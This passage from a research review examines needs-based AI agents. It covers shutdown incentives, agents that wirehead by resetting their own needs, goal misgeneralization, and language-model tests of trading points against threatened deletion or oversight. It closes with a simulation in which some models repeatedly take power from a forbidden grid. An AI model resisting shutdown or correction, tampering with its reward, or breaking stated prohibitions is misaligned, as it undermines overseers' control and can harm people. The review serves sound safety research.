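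Unreachable targets cause a different problem. Suppose one need is stuck about 20 units from its target, and another is 3 units away. Moving the first need one unit closer improves the score by 400 − 361 = 39, while moving the second one unit closer improves it by only 9 − 4 = 5. The agent will therefore neglect the second need as long as it can make slight progress on the first. Pihlakas calls such a goal a kind of "negative utility monster" and thinks that agents must sometimes give up on a need, but leaves open how they should decide when.

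### Needs and correction

People who run an AI system may want to switch it off or change its goals. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out the usual worry that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a goal gives an agent reason to continue only if the agent expects a better result from continuing than from stopping. It may not expect one if the task is finished or another system can take over. A preference to continue also matters only if the system has some means of resisting.

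In homeostatic reinforcement learning, reward is the reduction in drive, so an agent's total future reward can't exceed its present drive. If switching the agent off only ends its rewards, an agent with a drive of 36 has at most 36 to lose, and a satisfied agent has nothing to lose. If its needs keep growing back, the satisfied agent would do slightly better switched off, because with discounting, each departure from the set point slightly lowers its total reward. On these assumptions, Pihlakas is right about satisfied agents, but a hungry agent still has a reason to resist being switched off. A separate reward for finishing a task, or a penalty for dying, would add a reason for both to resist.

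An agent that would rather be off isn't ideal either, because it might misbehave in order to be switched off. *The Law of Stop* summarises three theorems showing that agents that meet modest-looking conditions often try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or try to get them to press it, even to their own detriment.

Changing a target raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent keeps a room at 20 degrees and learns that its owner plans to raise the target to 25. If it judges the future by its present target, the new setting will make the room 5 degrees too warm, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to assume that its targets may change. That assumption would solve the problem, but it is an extra design feature that doesn't follow from having targets. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests a different feature, uncertainty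 about the goal. An agent that thinks it may have misunderstood its goal has less reason to resist correction, because the correction might be right. An agent could have this uncertainty with or without needs.

Needs can also compete with instructions. *Interoceptive machine framework* proposes that a robot put its own condition ahead of its task. Such a robot might go to its charger even after someone had told it to keep away because of a gas leak. Pihlakas plans tests in which some agents can change other agents' goals, and those agents can obstruct the change. The published benchmarks don't yet include these tests, so the claim that homeostatic agents are easy to correct rests on argument.

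Moderate goals could also help if an agent turned out to have the wrong goals and wanted to rebel. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that they would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Suppose an agent values money by its square root. The certain $40 is worth about 6.3 to it and $100 is worth 10, so it would gamble for the $100 only if its chance of success were above 63%. An agent that valued every dollar equally would gamble at anything above 40%. People could therefore pay a risk-averse agent to cooperate in many cases where it would otherwise rebel. This agent has no set point, since more money is always better, but it shares the homeostatic agent's dislike of risk. It would still rebel if it was confident enough of winning or didn't trust people to pay.

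### Agents that can reset their own needs

A homeostatic agent may also wirehead, meaning that it finds a way to register its needs as met without doing anything useful. Some researchers hoped that limiting reward would prevent this, since an agent has little to gain by tampering with a signal that has a fixed maximum. Metoyer tested this with PPO on the same two grid tasks as in the study of learning speed. In both, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, then reach a goal square in the first task or pick up a ball in the second. The reward for finishing is at most 1 and is higher for finishing faster.

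The agents also had the same three needs as before (new views, picking things up and opening doors), which started at 0.5 each and grew over time. One of the agents' seven actions normally did nothing, but in the tampering experiments it set all three needs to zero, and the agent received the reward for reducing them.

In the first task, 71 of the 80 agents Metoyer trained without the reset action learned to solve the task, compared with only 2 of 80 matched agents that had it. In the second task, all 20 agents without the reset action succeeded, compared with none of the 20 that had it.

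### Why the reward doesn't explain the failure

Resetting the needs did not earn more reward than doing the task, so that cannot be the explanation. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the three needs each start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The rewards from the needs add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent can collect at most 0.75 from them in one attempt, however often it presses reset. It earns the full 0.75 from the first press if it presses straight away. Later presses only recover the reward it has lost as its needs grew.

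An agent that never finishes the task can therefore earn at most 0.75. An agent could instead press reset once and then solve the first task in 17 steps, a typical length for the shortest solution. It would earn the same 0.75 plus about 0.83 for the task after discounting, minus a small amount because its needs grow along the way. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. With the reset action available, the best solution found for each layout earned at least 1.46, nearly twice the most an agent can earn without finishing. The best policy tampers once or twice but also solves the task.

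So the failure comes from the learning, not from what the reward favours. The calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven square of cells. This limited view can't explain the failure, because agents with the same view nearly always solved the tasks when they had no reset action.

### What the agents learned instead

At the end of training, the agents were still choosing their actions almost at random, which doesn't fit the idea that they had learned to press reset over and over. An agent choosing purely at random among seven actions would press reset on about 14% of steps. Depending on a setting of the learning algorithm, the trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when their needs grew quickly. They had adjusted how often they pressed reset to how fast their needs grew,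 but had learned little else.

This was enough to keep the agents satisfied. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04. They earned about 0.7 in total, less than half of what the best solutions earn. In the first task they usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one attempt in six or seven.

Most of the agents with the reset action never learned the task, so they didn't abandon it for an easier reward. Of these 80 agents, 77 reached the goal at least once but failed in the end. Only 7 of the 77 had partly learned the task before getting worse. The other 70 had reached the goal by chance and never learned from it.

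Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts at random seldom reaches the goal, but it presses reset so often that it already gets nearly all the relief available. The frequent feedback from pressing reset may then outweigh the rare feedback from finishing the task. If so, the cap could be part of the problem, because an agent with little relief left to gain gets little guidance from its needs.

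### Controls and failed predictions

Metoyer also varied the reward and the penalty for pressing reset. All the agents in the table attempted the first task with the same learning settings. In the agents that had needs, those needs grew slowly.

| What the agents had | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 11 of 20 |
| Needs, with no reset action | 20 of 20 |
| Needs, with a free reset action | 1 of 20 |
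| Needs, with a cost of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 |
| Needs, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |
| Needs, with a cost of 1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped as long as the agents couldn't reset them. When the agents could reset them freely, having needs was worse than having none. This comparison holds for only one setting of the learning algorithm, because with the other setting the agents learned nothing from the task reward alone.

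A moderate penalty solved the problem. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops tampering when the penalty is above about 0.011. Agents in the full task failed just below this threshold and succeeded well above it. At a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still pressed reset at least once per attempt, but all 20 solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would. They learned more slowly than agents with no reset action.

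That was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the results didn't support. Several of the other unsupported hypotheses concerned an exploit that needs no reset action. When needs grew quickly, some agents kept picking up the key and dropping it, since every pick-up relieved a need. The results supported neither Metoyer's formula for how often this would happen nor the theory that agents got stuck in the cycle before they found the goal. Metoyer also expected the same exploit in the second task, but there it appeared early in training and then disappeared. The exploit lowered the agent's reward, because the other two needs rose almost to their maximum while the agent kept relieving one. Agents can thus fall into exploits that lower their own reward, and researchers can't yet reliably predict when.

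The experiments used two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, in nearly the same configuration throughout. PPO includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, which may have helped keep the agents' choices random. Other algorithms might do better, but PPO is a standard method, and one failure of this kind is enough to show that a limit on reward doesn't prevent wireheading.

### What an upper limit guarantees

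Capping the reward for satisfying needs limits how much an agent can gain from them, whether honestly or by tampering. If finishing a task earns more than that limit, no policy that abandons the task can be the best one. This is an advantage over an unlimited reward, which an agent could collect forever without doing any work.

The guarantee depends on a separate task reward that the agent can't reset. Metoyer's agents had one, but in Pihlakas's design the task can itself be a need, such as the target of 100 paperclips. An agent that could set its paperclip counter to 100 would get a perfect score without making any paperclips. The limit would then offer no protection, because the agent would gain nothing more by making them.

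Having a body might offer some protection against an agent tampering with its own needs. In Metoyer's experiments a need was only a number, so setting it to zero did the agent no harm. If a robot tampers with its battery gauge, its battery still runs down, and a robot that had learned from shutting down this way might leave the gauge alone. But it would then have a reason to stop the people in charge of it from cutting off its power.

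Limiting the reward an agent can gain doesn't limit the effort it will make or the harm it may do to get it. Nor does it ensure that training will produce an agent that does what is rewarded. Penalizing the reset action did restore task performance, but designers can only penalize forms of tampering that they already know about and can detect.

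## Goal misgeneralization in agents with and without drives

Training can produce the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and no agent tampers with it, as with the imagined delivery robot that learns to seek out red doors. The standard examples of this goal misgeneralization come from agents that had no needs, so they are evidence about the causal claim that goals arise only from drives. We can also use them to work out what a drive would have changed.

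### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple video games and then changed one feature of each game. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't completely ignoring the coin.

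Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. Agents trained this way also learned to find coins in the rest of the level.

In a maze game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the way the network learns.

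In the keys and chests task, the agent collected keys in a maze and used one key for each chest it opened. It earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

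Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. They compared two explanations of a path through a small grid: an agent was heading for some square, or a mechanism was following a rule without any aim. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the place where its goal used to be. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is mathematically similar to Dennett's intentional stance and does not depend on whether the agent has needs. It quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

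The same failure can occur in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the model learned to choose answers by position.

### Consistent preferences without needs

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents come to prefer when their training is consistent with more than one preference. Their agents moved through mazes, earning 1 point for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and losing 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million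 more. Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Twelve of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. If object A has score *V*ᴬ and object B has score *V*ᴮ, the chance of choosing A is

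1 / (1 + 10^((*V*ᴮ − *V*ᴬ)/400))

If one object's score is 100 points higher than another's, an agent should choose it 64% of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the agent should choose A over C 76% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. This average covers almost 300 agents because it also includes agents that trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

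Early goals also persisted after retraining. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. But when the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on another red object before red crosses valued red more, and crosses much less, than one trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young's model of this learning explains both results. In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the values of the goal object's colour and shape equally until they add up to 4.

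| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, later training doesn't lower the value of blue or diamonds, so both values remain. In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, and it gets half of the 2 points still missing.

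Steven Byrnes had described a similar effect in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Once a desire predicts reward well, no prediction error remains to change it, so the first desire that works tends to stay. Brown and Young's evidence is narrow because they used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, only in mazes, and trained each agent once. A version of their model that ignored training order also did almost as well as the full one.

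Whether these preferences are goals depends on the test. They count as goals on Dennett's account, at least for objects that an agent reliably seeks, because we can use them to predict what the agent will do in mazes it has never seen. They also count as goals on Butlin's account, because the agents learned which moves to make from the results of those moves.

The evidence is incomplete by Dickinson and Balleine's standard. The agents reached their preferred objects from new starting points, but the experiment didn't include outcome devaluation. A policy that has stopped learning can't adjust when crosses no longer earn reward, so it would presumably keep going to them. The agents' old goals persisted, but this doesn't count as failing a devaluation test, because in the main analysis the first object was absent from the second stage and the agents never experienced it as worthless. They resemble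 the rats that kept pressing for a food because they had never eaten it while full.

The agents show that stable, ranked preferences can arise without a drive. If such preferences count as goals, the causal claim is false. A system without needs could also pass a devaluation test, if someone insisted on that as well. The agents did need a reward to start with, though. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx raised the problem that if reward consists in satisfying learned goals, it is unclear where those goals come from, because learning them already requires something to aim at. In Brown and Young's mazes, that starting point was a designer's rule about coloured shapes.

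### When rare cases let a wrong goal survive

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few well-chosen training levels may not always be enough, despite the 2% result in CoinRun. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal loses up to 1 point in 1% of the training levels and nothing in the rest. Its average loss is then at most 0.01 points. If training ends when the agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, the agent can still have the wrong goal.

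Their alternative uses regret, the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score. A second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the program keeps choosing mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. An agent whose regret is at most 0.01 in its worst level also has an average regret of at most 0.01 over any mixture of levels, so a wrong goal can no longer survive just because the levels that reveal it are rare.

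Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the methods in three small grid games. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of training levels to be revealing to learn the right goal in the keys and chests game and in the game where the cheese was usually in a corner. In the game where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer revealing levels. The best of them worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score.

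This calculation is rarely possible outside small games. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. The agent seldom gets a high score by chance in a level with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels and that the agent can train on them.

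### A satiating need for keys

An agent whose need for keys can be satisfied might seem unable to make the mistake in keys and chests. Suppose a designer adds a need for keys with a set point of 3, and the drive is the square of the difference between 3 and the number of keys the agent is carrying. As in homeostatic RL, the agent receives a reward equal to the reduction in drive.

| Keys carried | Reward for picking up another key | Reward for using up a key |
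|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose also that opening a chest earns 2 points, and that the agent maximizes its total reward, without discounting. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests, it picks up three keys and takes no more until it uses one. Each time it opens a chest, it earns 2 points but loses 1 for the key it used, then earns that point back by picking up a replacement. The agent opens all three chests and ends up with three spare keys. It leaves four keys on the floor, whereas an agent with an unlimited desire for keys would collect all ten.

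In a training level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same agent collects all three keys and opens one chest. Opening another would earn it 2 points but lose it 3, because no key is left to replace the one it uses. The agent therefore keeps its other two keys, although it could open two more chests with them. An agent rewarded only for opening chests would have used all three keys.

The set point limits how many keys the agent seeks, but it doesn't make the agent seek them in order to open chests. The designer could fix this example by giving more than 5 points for a chest, which would make even the last key worth using. That works because the designer already knows that chests matter more than keys, and a designer who knew this could also reward only chests and train on levels with plenty of keys.

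The set point also has to suit the level. In a maze with six chests and six keys, an agent that wanted to carry only three keys could still open several chests by replacing keys as it used them. But if the game closed off the area with the keys before the agent reached the chests, the agent would arrive with too few. And if its need for keys grew back over time, it would go back to collecting them even after it had opened every chest.

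### A drive in the reward and a goal in the policy

The calculation holds only if the agent does whatever earns the most reward, and an agent that has misgeneralized its goal may not. If every training level contains exactly three keys, "pick up every key" and "pick up keys until you have three" produce the same behaviour throughout training. The agent never receives the −1 for taking a fourth key, so it may learn the first rule and collect all ten keys in the test. Its policy would then lack the satiating need that is built into the reward.

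CoinRun shows how far a policy can depart from its reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting coins. The agents had two learned parts, a critic that estimated future reward and an actor that chose the moves. The critic's estimate rose at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. To find out what the actor was heading for, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, yet in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall.

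The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why such differences are possible. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't give the agent a description of the designer's aim, and the agent need not come to value reward itself. Some agents, including some language models, may still learn to seek reward, but this is only one possible result of training.

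A drive in the reward can nevertheless produce a drive in the policy. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the policy of their simulated four-legged animal after training and then tested how it foraged. Two of the policy's 69 inputs were the animal's nutrient levels, so it could still adjust its foraging to its needs. Without those two inputs, the same reward could not have produced a policy that responded directly to hunger. To check for a drive, a researcher should therefore change the agent's internal need after training instead of reading the reward formula.

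Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment suggests that a drive could also be located in inborn circuits that adjust the value of a plan to the body's present needs. A designer could similarly give the key-collecting agent a fixed rule that penalises plans for getting a fourth key. This rule could work even if training had never included a fourth key, as long as the agent correctly predicted that a plan would lead to one. The rule would not specify what the agent should do with the keys.

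### Sweeteners and drugs

Animals have real drives and still pursue the wrong things. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever that delivered water sweetened with saccharin and one that delivered an injection of cocaine. Saccharin has no calories, and the rats were not short of food or water, but 94% preferred the saccharin. Raising the dose of cocaine didn't change this. Sugar water was just as popular, so the calories made no obvious difference.

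Lenoir and colleagues think that the taste for sweetness evolved where sugar was scarce. Sweet foods usually supplied energy, so seeking sweetness was a good way to get it. Saccharin separates sweetness from energy, much as moving the coin separated the coin from the end of the level. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, saccharin's sweet taste makes the animal overestimate how much its drive will fall. The parallel with a trained agent isn't exact, because evolution supplied the liking for sweetness and each rat learned only which lever led to it.

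Sweeteners don't always disrupt regulation. *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners* found that healthy young adults had similar changes in appetite after sugary drinks and drinks with low-calorie sweeteners. Blood flow in the hypothalamus didn't differ significantly between the drinks either, though some of the sweeteners altered activity in brain regions involved in reward.

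Drugs can do more damage because they can make an animal neglect its needs. In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024) gave mice cocaine or morphine for five days. The mice ate and drank less than untreated mice and lost weight. The researchers also recorded from 111 cells of one type in the nucleus accumbens. Only five responded to cocaine alone, and most of the cells that cocaine activated also responded to food or water. Cells that responded to all three responded most strongly to cocaine. When the researchers silenced neurons in this region, the drugs no longer reduced eating and drinking.

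*Dopamine Drives Feedforward Inhibition to Orexin Feeding System* reports that mice came to prefer the side of a box where they had received morphine, and that they also ate less and lost weight. The reduced eating alone doesn't show that the mice were pursuing the drug, because the experimenters injected it. Drugs like morphine act directly on the brain's reward circuits, so seeking them is closer to wireheading than to running past a coin. According to *The traps of adaptation*, some theories of addiction propose that repeated use changes the drive itself by raising a set point, so that a small dose no longer causes euphoria and going without causes withdrawal. On such a theory, an addicted animal regulates itself around the wrong value.

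Drives are still useful despite these cases. Hunger normally gets animals fed, and most rats in nature never encounter saccharin. But a drive works through signals such as taste, and an animal can learn to pursue a signal that no longer accompanies what the body needs. A machine given a drive could make the same kind of error.

### What each view implies

Most of the main views about goals were developed to answer other questions, so we have to infer what they imply about goal misgeneralization. The table shows how each view applies to the agent that collects useless keys.

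| View | The key-collecting agent | Implication for wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | It has no goal of its own, so it can't have acquired a wrong one | The unwanted behaviour can still occur, and the view doesn't predict when |
| Learned function | It has a goal, but its history may not settle whether the goal is keys or chests | Errors depend on which outcomes training failed to separate |
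| Homeostatic RL | Its desire for keys doesn't depend on any need | With a need, the pursuit should weaken when the need is met, and go wrong when the agent misjudges what will meet it |
| Interoceptive theories | It has no bodily signals to mark some options as bad | Such signals might steer an agent away from risks to itself, but they don't determine what it seeks |
| Built-in needs | It has nothing at stake, so wasted effort doesn't hurt it | A vulnerable agent should abandon goals that damage it |

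Learned-function accounts have difficulty identifying the agent's goal in these cases. Training strengthened key collecting because keys led to open chests, so on these accounts an agent that collects useless keys is making a mistake about how to get chests, like a bird that learned to peck red pellets for food and then pecks a red bead. Someone who relies on present behaviour would say that the agent simply wants keys. CoinRun is harder still, because the coin and the end of the level always came together, so the training history gives no clear reason to name one as the goal. However, both descriptions lead to the same practical advice, which is to train the agent where the two outcomes do not always occur together.

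Homeostatic RL predicts that if a need controls the wrong pursuit, researchers should be able to reduce that pursuit by satisfying the need, without retraining the agent. Changing an internal variable shouldn't have this effect on an agent with an unlimited goal. This test could help researchers find out what an agent is pursuing, but it wouldn't correct the goal.

People who favour built-in needs usually want more than an extra term in the reward. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) requires a vulnerable body, in which a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. Suppose carrying each key drained the agent's battery, and a low battery slowed it down. Hoarding keys would then make it harder for the agent to reach its charger, so it might learn to carry only what it could use.

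Having a vulnerable body to maintain would help when the wrong goal harms the agent. It would not correct a delivery robot that seeks out red doors, because taking a parcel to the wrong house uses no more energy than taking it to the right one and inconveniences only the customer. A fair test would train two groups of agents on the same levels, give only one group a vulnerable body, and include some wrong goals that harm the agent and some that harm only others. If the vulnerable agents did better only on the goals that harm the agent, self-interest would explain their advantage, and designers would still need another way to protect users.

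### Whether an imitated goal can do harm

If trained systems only imitate having goals, how much we should worry about their having the wrong ones depends on what imitation means. By Dickinson and Balleine's standard, a system that imitates a goal is only responding to cues. It is often less dangerous than a system that has the goal, because it fails when someone blocks its usual route, as the policy that had memorised one path did when it started elsewhere.

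On the self-maintenance view, a system may have no goal of its own and merely imitate having one, however well it plans, gets around obstacles and recovers from mistakes. We therefore can't predict what a system will do from the claim that it has no goal. If a robot takes medicine to the wrong house, the patient goes without it whether the robot had a goal or imitated having one.

Langosco and colleagues argue that the danger comes from agents that competently pursue the wrong objective. An incapable agent can cause accidents, but such an agent can use its abilities to bring about outcomes that an incapable one never could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that making an agent's abilities more robust without also correcting its goal could make matters worse. For example, an agent with the red-door goal would deliver more parcels to the wrong addresses if it navigated better.

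A policy that steers towards an outcome may keep people from switching it off, even if it has no stake in its own existence. This could happen if training has made it good at removing obstacles and a person at the off switch is one of them. A defender of the self-maintenance view could still reply that the policy has no reason of its own to resist.

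## What language models do when given needs, costs and rewards

Experimenters can describe a need, a cost or a reward to a language model in words and see whether the description changes what the model does, which they can't do with a maze-running agent. The method's weakness is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who avoid pain and fear death. A model could therefore make the expected choices without having the goals they suggest.

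### Points, pain and pleasure

Animals will endure discomfort if the benefit is large enough, such as cold to get better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, looked for similar trade-offs in nine language models. Each model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and got that number of points. The researchers told it to maximise its points but warned that picking 3 would cause a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. In another version, they said that picking 2 would bring a moment of pleasure. They ran every version 50 times. When they mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model always picked 3.

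Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points when the pain was mild and mostly gave them up once it passed a threshold. For GPT-4o, each extra unit of pain cut the odds of picking 3 by a factor of five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 prioritized avoiding pain at every intensity. GPT-4o also gave up points for enough pleasure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

Some of the results look like reactions to particular words. When the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ gave up the points as the pain got worse, but went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus never took the points, and it refused to play at all in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain. An agent trying to avoid pain should have avoided the worst pain most.

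Keeling and colleagues think some models may represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behavior, but they don't conclude that any model feels pain. A novelist needs the same knowledge to write a believable character, and can use it without being in pain.

### The role-play objection

Keeling and colleagues point out that a model that behaves as if it had feelings may have them, or it may be using patterns from its training text to produce the outward signs of feelings, which some researchers describe as mimicry or role-play. The same uncertainty applies to goals. A model that gives up points to avoid shutdown may have the goal of staying on, or it may be writing what a character in its position would do.

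The objection is strongest when the role depends on a single prompt. An actor playing a thirsty man will pretend to drink from an empty glass, but a man who is thirsty will look for water. If a model has a goal, it should change its actions when it learns that they no longer achieve it, and it should keep the goal when the setting changes. A role could pass these tests too, if the model played it in every setting and adjusted its actions to their results. On Dennett's account, such a role would be a goal, though representationalists would still want to know what was happening inside the model.

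Anthropic, which develops Claude, notes that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. It may then play the role of a model that is passing a test.

The points game can't show whether the model has a goal or is playing a role well. No one could verify that picking 3 caused any pain, and each run was a separate prompt, so the model got no feedback on whether the threat was real.

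### Threats aimed at the model itself

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with consequences that could happen to a model. In five versions of the game, picking 3 would lead to less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 would earn the model free time. They tested eight models at 11 intensities, from 0 to 10, with 50 samples at each. An intensity of 0 meant no consequence, so a model that understood the game had no reason to give up the points.

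Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (47.9%). Mikaelson and colleagues counted a trade-off as coherent only if choices shifted far enough, and always in the same direction, as the intensity rose. Five combinations (10.4%) met this standard. Four of these switched abruptly at some intensity, and one changed gradually. The paper also gives a figure of 8.3%, which matches the four abrupt switches alone. Another 17 combinations showed a weak or irregular response, and 26 showed no trade-off.

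In an imaginary game, models could gain one extra point by picking 3 instead of 2, but were told that picking 3 carried a chance of deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the extra point when the chance was zero and gave it up when the chance was 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% chance and refused at 50%. A system that valued its own survival would be unlikely to risk a 40% chance of deletion for one point, unless it didn't believe the threat.

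GPT-4o seems to have reacted to the mere mention of shutdown. The curve Mikaelson and colleagues fitted to its choices implies that it took the points only about 10% of the time even at an intensity of 0, when there was no shutdown to avoid.

The 10.4% figure may still be too low, because a single reversal made a response count as irregular. Suppose a model's true chance of picking 3 is 60% at one intensity and 55% at the next. With 50 samples at each, there is about a 27% chance that the second set will contain more 3s than the first. A model whose preference shifts steadily and gradually could therefore easily be counted as irregular. In five of the 17 cases labelled "weak", the share of answers going to the model's main choice ranged from 0 to 100%, so those responses were not weak.

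The only gradual case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities, is also doubtful. The published prompt describes the ends of the restriction scale as lengths of shutdown, apparently by mistake, so it isn't clear which consequence the model was responding to.

Models might avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from scoring in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that they were playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, giving up the points at an intensity of about 4 instead of 7. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16. The loss of significance could be due to the smaller sample, which had 10 responses at each intensity instead of 50.

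These results make it unlikely that all the models were protecting future points. They don't show that the models cared about the consequences themselves, because a model could be playing a character who fears deletion, and that character would fear it in the last round too. The points game has the same limitation. But the irregular choices are evidence against a single stable preference, whether the model's own or a character's.

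### Keeping a number near a target

An animal has to regulate its needs throughout its life, so a one-off choice doesn't represent hunger well. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on a longer task. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the level of a variable and decided how much to add to it. The level also rose or fell at random. Each unit added earned 1 point, but if the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. After each step, it saw these gains and losses along with the full history of the run.

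Both models largely kept a single variable near its target but had trouble regulating two independent variables. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them and finished 227 units above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts. On the second-to-last step it added 325 units and earned 325 points, but lost 109,840 points because the level was then 10,984 units too high.

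Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, though they don't claim to know the cause. An agent maximising its points would have stopped adding units much earlier. One explanation they suggest is that the models continue the pattern of their own recent answers, so that after 20, 25 and 30, the most likely next number is 35, whatever the consequences. If that is right, the failure is closer to a habit than to pursuing the wrong goal.

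The study included only ten runs per model in each task and gives no overall failure rate. Both models were small and from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. But the failures show that stating a bounded goal in the instructions, which some researchers hope would make AI safer, doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour.

Success at this task wouldn't show whether a model has a goal or is playing a role. A model can keep a number near 100 because someone asked it to, just as a nurse can keep a patient's blood sugar within range without being hungry. Failure is more informative. When GPT-4o mini ignored a loss of more than 100,000 points, the stated goal was no longer controlling its behaviour, whether that goal had been real or part of a role.

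### Agents with failing batteries

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of the same model had to survive 13 turns of a simulation. Each copy lost one unit of power per turn, and the simulation removed any copy that ran out. The copies could draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. Their prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it was forbidden.

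Some of the 11 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. Qwen2.5-72B used it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when the agents had enough to survive from the start. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models broke the rule, as one would expect if low power worked like hunger.

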